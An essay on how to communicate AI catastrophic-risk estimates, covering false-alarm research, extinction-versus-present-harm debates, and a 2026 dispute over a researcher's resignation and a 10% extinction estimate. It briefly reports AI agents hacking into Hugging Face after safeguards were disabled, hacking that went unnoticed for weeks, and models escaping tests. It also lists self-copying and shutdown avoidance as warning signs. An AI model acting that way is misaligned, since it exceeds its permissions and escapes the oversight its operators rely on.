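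OpenAI's explanation was worse than its decision. The company did not say how much misuse it expected, how likely that misuse was, or which findings would lead it to release or withhold the model. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether OpenAI was being cautious or seeking publicity, and critics of later warnings have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm. Several of the harms OpenAI described did occur, but with more capable models.

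### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm about AI might lead people to ignore the next warning. Some of the best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Simmons and Sutter estimated that where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. False alarms affected casualties about as much as how early the warning came, so they doubted that forecasters could save lives by improving one at the expense of the other.

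Surveys of the public have produced mixed results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, and that people's impressions of how often false alarms happened did not match the actual rates. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no evidence that a county's false alarms affected whether people took shelter. Residents who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they would act.

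Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, because people may not do what they say they would. But a county's rate of false alarms could be related to other dangers, such as storms that are hard to see coming, and statistical controls may not fully account for those dangers. The effect is probably real in some places and too small to detect in others. It doesn't support the claim that one false alarm destroys public trust.

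In a laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night, after receiving advice, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, though a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their trust in the advice and their decisions.

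That last result is probably the most useful one for AI. If people hear "there is a 10% chance" and nothing happens, they have no reason to think the forecaster was wrong, as they would if they had heard only "disaster is coming". The rest of the evidence applies less well to AI. After a tornado warning, people need to shelter for less than an hour, and they soon learn whether the warning was right. Warnings about AI can call for years of expensive precautions, and people may never find out whether they were needed.

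### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

People may believe a warning and still be harmed by it if it makes them care less about other problems. Critics have often made this objection to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans.

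One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all be similar in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

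The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) |
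| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by about a twentieth of the scale, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Regardless of what they had read, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones in terms of both capability and likelihood.

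This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes a person less worried about bias or job losses. But a person can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a government department that hires ten people to work on loss of control may have to do without ten people working on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and notes that the effects on funding, regulation and institutions' priorities remain open. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to months of news coverage.

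*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds weak points in most of them. One premise is that talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI companies, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when a warning is very abstract, covers only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. People writing warnings can reduce this risk by avoiding those features.

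Experts' concern about one AI risk doesn't seem to displace their concern about others either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert chose the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

Warnings of extinction may instead fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more readily. Most of these researchers worked for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they were looking for messages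 that raise concern, not necessarily those that describe the risk most accurately.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. By the next day, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

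*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon. Hubinger's 10% covered ten years. Coxon gave no probability and only reported what his colleagues believed about the period to the end of the decade, which was a little over four years. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points fall before the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk. Even 4% probably overstates Hubinger's estimate for that period, because he was worried about later systems. He described the risk from existing models as "low", as Nairobi Law Monthly reported, and feared that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

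Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, mentioned that the current risk is low, but changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's original post. A forecast that assumes no safeguards is quite different from one that already accounts for whatever safeguards people build.

Hubinger's estimate is also well above what surveys of experts have found. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, assuming rapid AI progress, gave a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least twice that chance to a worse event in less than half the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers,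 who typically answered 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified that humans lost control of AI. The match with Hubinger's figure is superficial, because those questions covered more than extinction and set no ten-year limit. The two survey answers are also inconsistent, since a catastrophe through loss of control can't be more likely than a catastrophe by any route.

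Coxon and Hubinger's best argument is that leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, while the person responsible for aligning it at one of them says there is no plan for aligning it. He is describing his own work, which he knows as well as anyone. This argument does not depend on the 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, similarly wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and pointed to models that had broken out of tests and into real companies. If nobody knows how to control a system, its developers need some other reason to expect building it to be safe.

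People questioned Coxon's motives, partly because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warnings that a product is dangerous can make it seem powerful. But Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This supports his sincerity but limits his evidence, because he was predicting future behaviour rather than reporting misconduct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

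### Marcus, Ball and Lambert reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought that Coxon and Hubinger were credible witnesses to what people in their companies believe. But skill at building AI does not make someone an expert on war, and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that nobody had properly explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing every one of them. This is his best argument, because Hubinger's one-line estimate leaves out that step. It is consistent with the RAND researchers' finding that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, though a superintelligence might find a route that its critics had not.

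Marcus's full title ends with "by 2030", and Hubinger's period ran to 2036, so both men could be right. Marcus also accused people who warn of extinction of making AI companies richer, saying that investors put in billions more after each warning. He didn't compare this with what investors would have done without the warnings, and ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Even if he is right, that is a reason to regret the warnings and doesn't affect whether they are true.

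The science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but complained in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that journalists had not asked how Hubinger arrived at his number. Gold argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert measurement, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The objection is fair, but it also applies to low estimates.

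Ball's best argument is about responsibility. News reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face, as if the break-in were a natural disaster. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. People who see the incident as a security failure will ask who should have prevented it and what the law should require of them.

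He goes too far when he adds that the AI was not out of control because its operators could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. They weren't, and in some cases OpenAI did not know about its agents' hacking for weeks, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert in his newsletter Interconnects. An off switch gives little protection if nobody knows it is needed. In a second essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball said that the real counter-argument concerned the framing and not the probabilities, which doesn't tell readers whether 10% is too high.

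Lambert took a position between the two camps. He thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, were well worth debating. He expected human and organisational bottlenecks to slow AI's self-improvement. He also worried that the publicity would push everyone towards the extremes.

The table sets out what each of them claimed.

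| | Event | Period | Basis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | To the end of the decade | Colleagues' beliefs | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Personal judgement, no alignment plan | More than 10%, no upper limit |
| Marcus | AI kills all humans | By 2030 | No convincing route to extinction | None given, nothing to worry about |
| Ball | AI destroys humanity | None given | No stated basis for the warnings | None given |
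| Lambert | Complete extinction | None given | Limits on AI's self-improvement | Too low to discuss |

None of the five gave a range with both a lower and an upper end. Their disagreement becomes clearer if Hubinger's estimate is broken into parts:

Chance of extinction = chance that somebody builds superintelligence in time × chance that nobody can control it × chance that it then kills everyone

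If the three parts were 50%, 50% and 40% (Hubinger gave no such figures), they would multiply to 10%. Lambert mainly disputes the first part. If it is 5%, the result falls to 1%. Marcus mainly disputes the third. If that is 1%, with the first back at 50%, the result is 0.25%. The lack of an alignment plan concerns only the second part, so Hubinger could be right about his own field and still be wrong about extinction. Showing that he is no expert on war doesn't refute him unless his critics also have grounds for thinking the third number is small.

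Writing from outside the field, Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not told the public what to do. Axios observed that "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty in an AI laboratory, but to most people it sounds like Boeing's head of safety admitting to a 10% risk that the company's next generation of planes will end in disaster. Coxon could have served both audiences better with a few more sentences of explanation.

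### A model statement

This statement describes one risk in 80 words:

There is a 0.1% to 1% chance, depending on how fast AI improves, that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Both figures are median forecasts from a panel of AI experts in mid-2026. They are uncertain mainly because there are no past cases to test such forecasts against. The estimate would rise if a trial showed that AI greatly helped novices make a virus, and fall if safeguards were proven to stop determined attackers.

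The range shows how the forecast varies with the speed of AI progress, and does not cover all the disagreement among experts. A longer version would give the spread of individual answers and the higher forecasts for later dates. It would also restate the percentages as odds of one in 1,000 to one in 100, because people respond so differently to the two.

The statement doesn't recommend anything. If a writer wants to add a recommendation, it belongs in a separate sentence, so that a reader can accept the estimate without accepting the recommendation.

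A small difference in wording can change a figure tenfold. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.9%. If a 10% risk falls by 0.1% of itself, to 9.99%, the expected number is about 800,000.

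An assessment has probably slipped into alarmism if:

- it gives a probability without saying what would happen or by when;
- it moves between "catastrophe" and "extinction" as if they were the same;
- its only basis is that the speaker works in the industry;
- it quotes the worst test result without the conditions of the test;
- no evidence could lower the estimate.

It has probably slipped into dismissal if:

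- it treats a number with no good basis as though it were zero;
- it answers the speaker's age, motives or friends instead of the argument;
- it takes the absence of a disaster so far as proof of safety;
- it relies on a finding of low risk for models that have since been replaced;
- it stops at an objection that already has a well-known reply. Gowers admits that he used to do this, by arguing that AI could not want to kill anyone because it might not have wants at all. The usual reply is that a system can pursue a goal, as a chess program does, without wanting anything in the human sense.

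Some events should lead an assessor to revise an estimate, upwards or downwards, without waiting for the next scheduled review:

- a new laboratory trial measures how much current models help novices;
- independent testers find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down;
- AI agents do serious damage, or only luck prevents it;
- researchers show that a method of alignment or control still works on much more capable models;
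- AI progress turns out clearly faster or slower than the estimate assumed;
- a developer releases the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.
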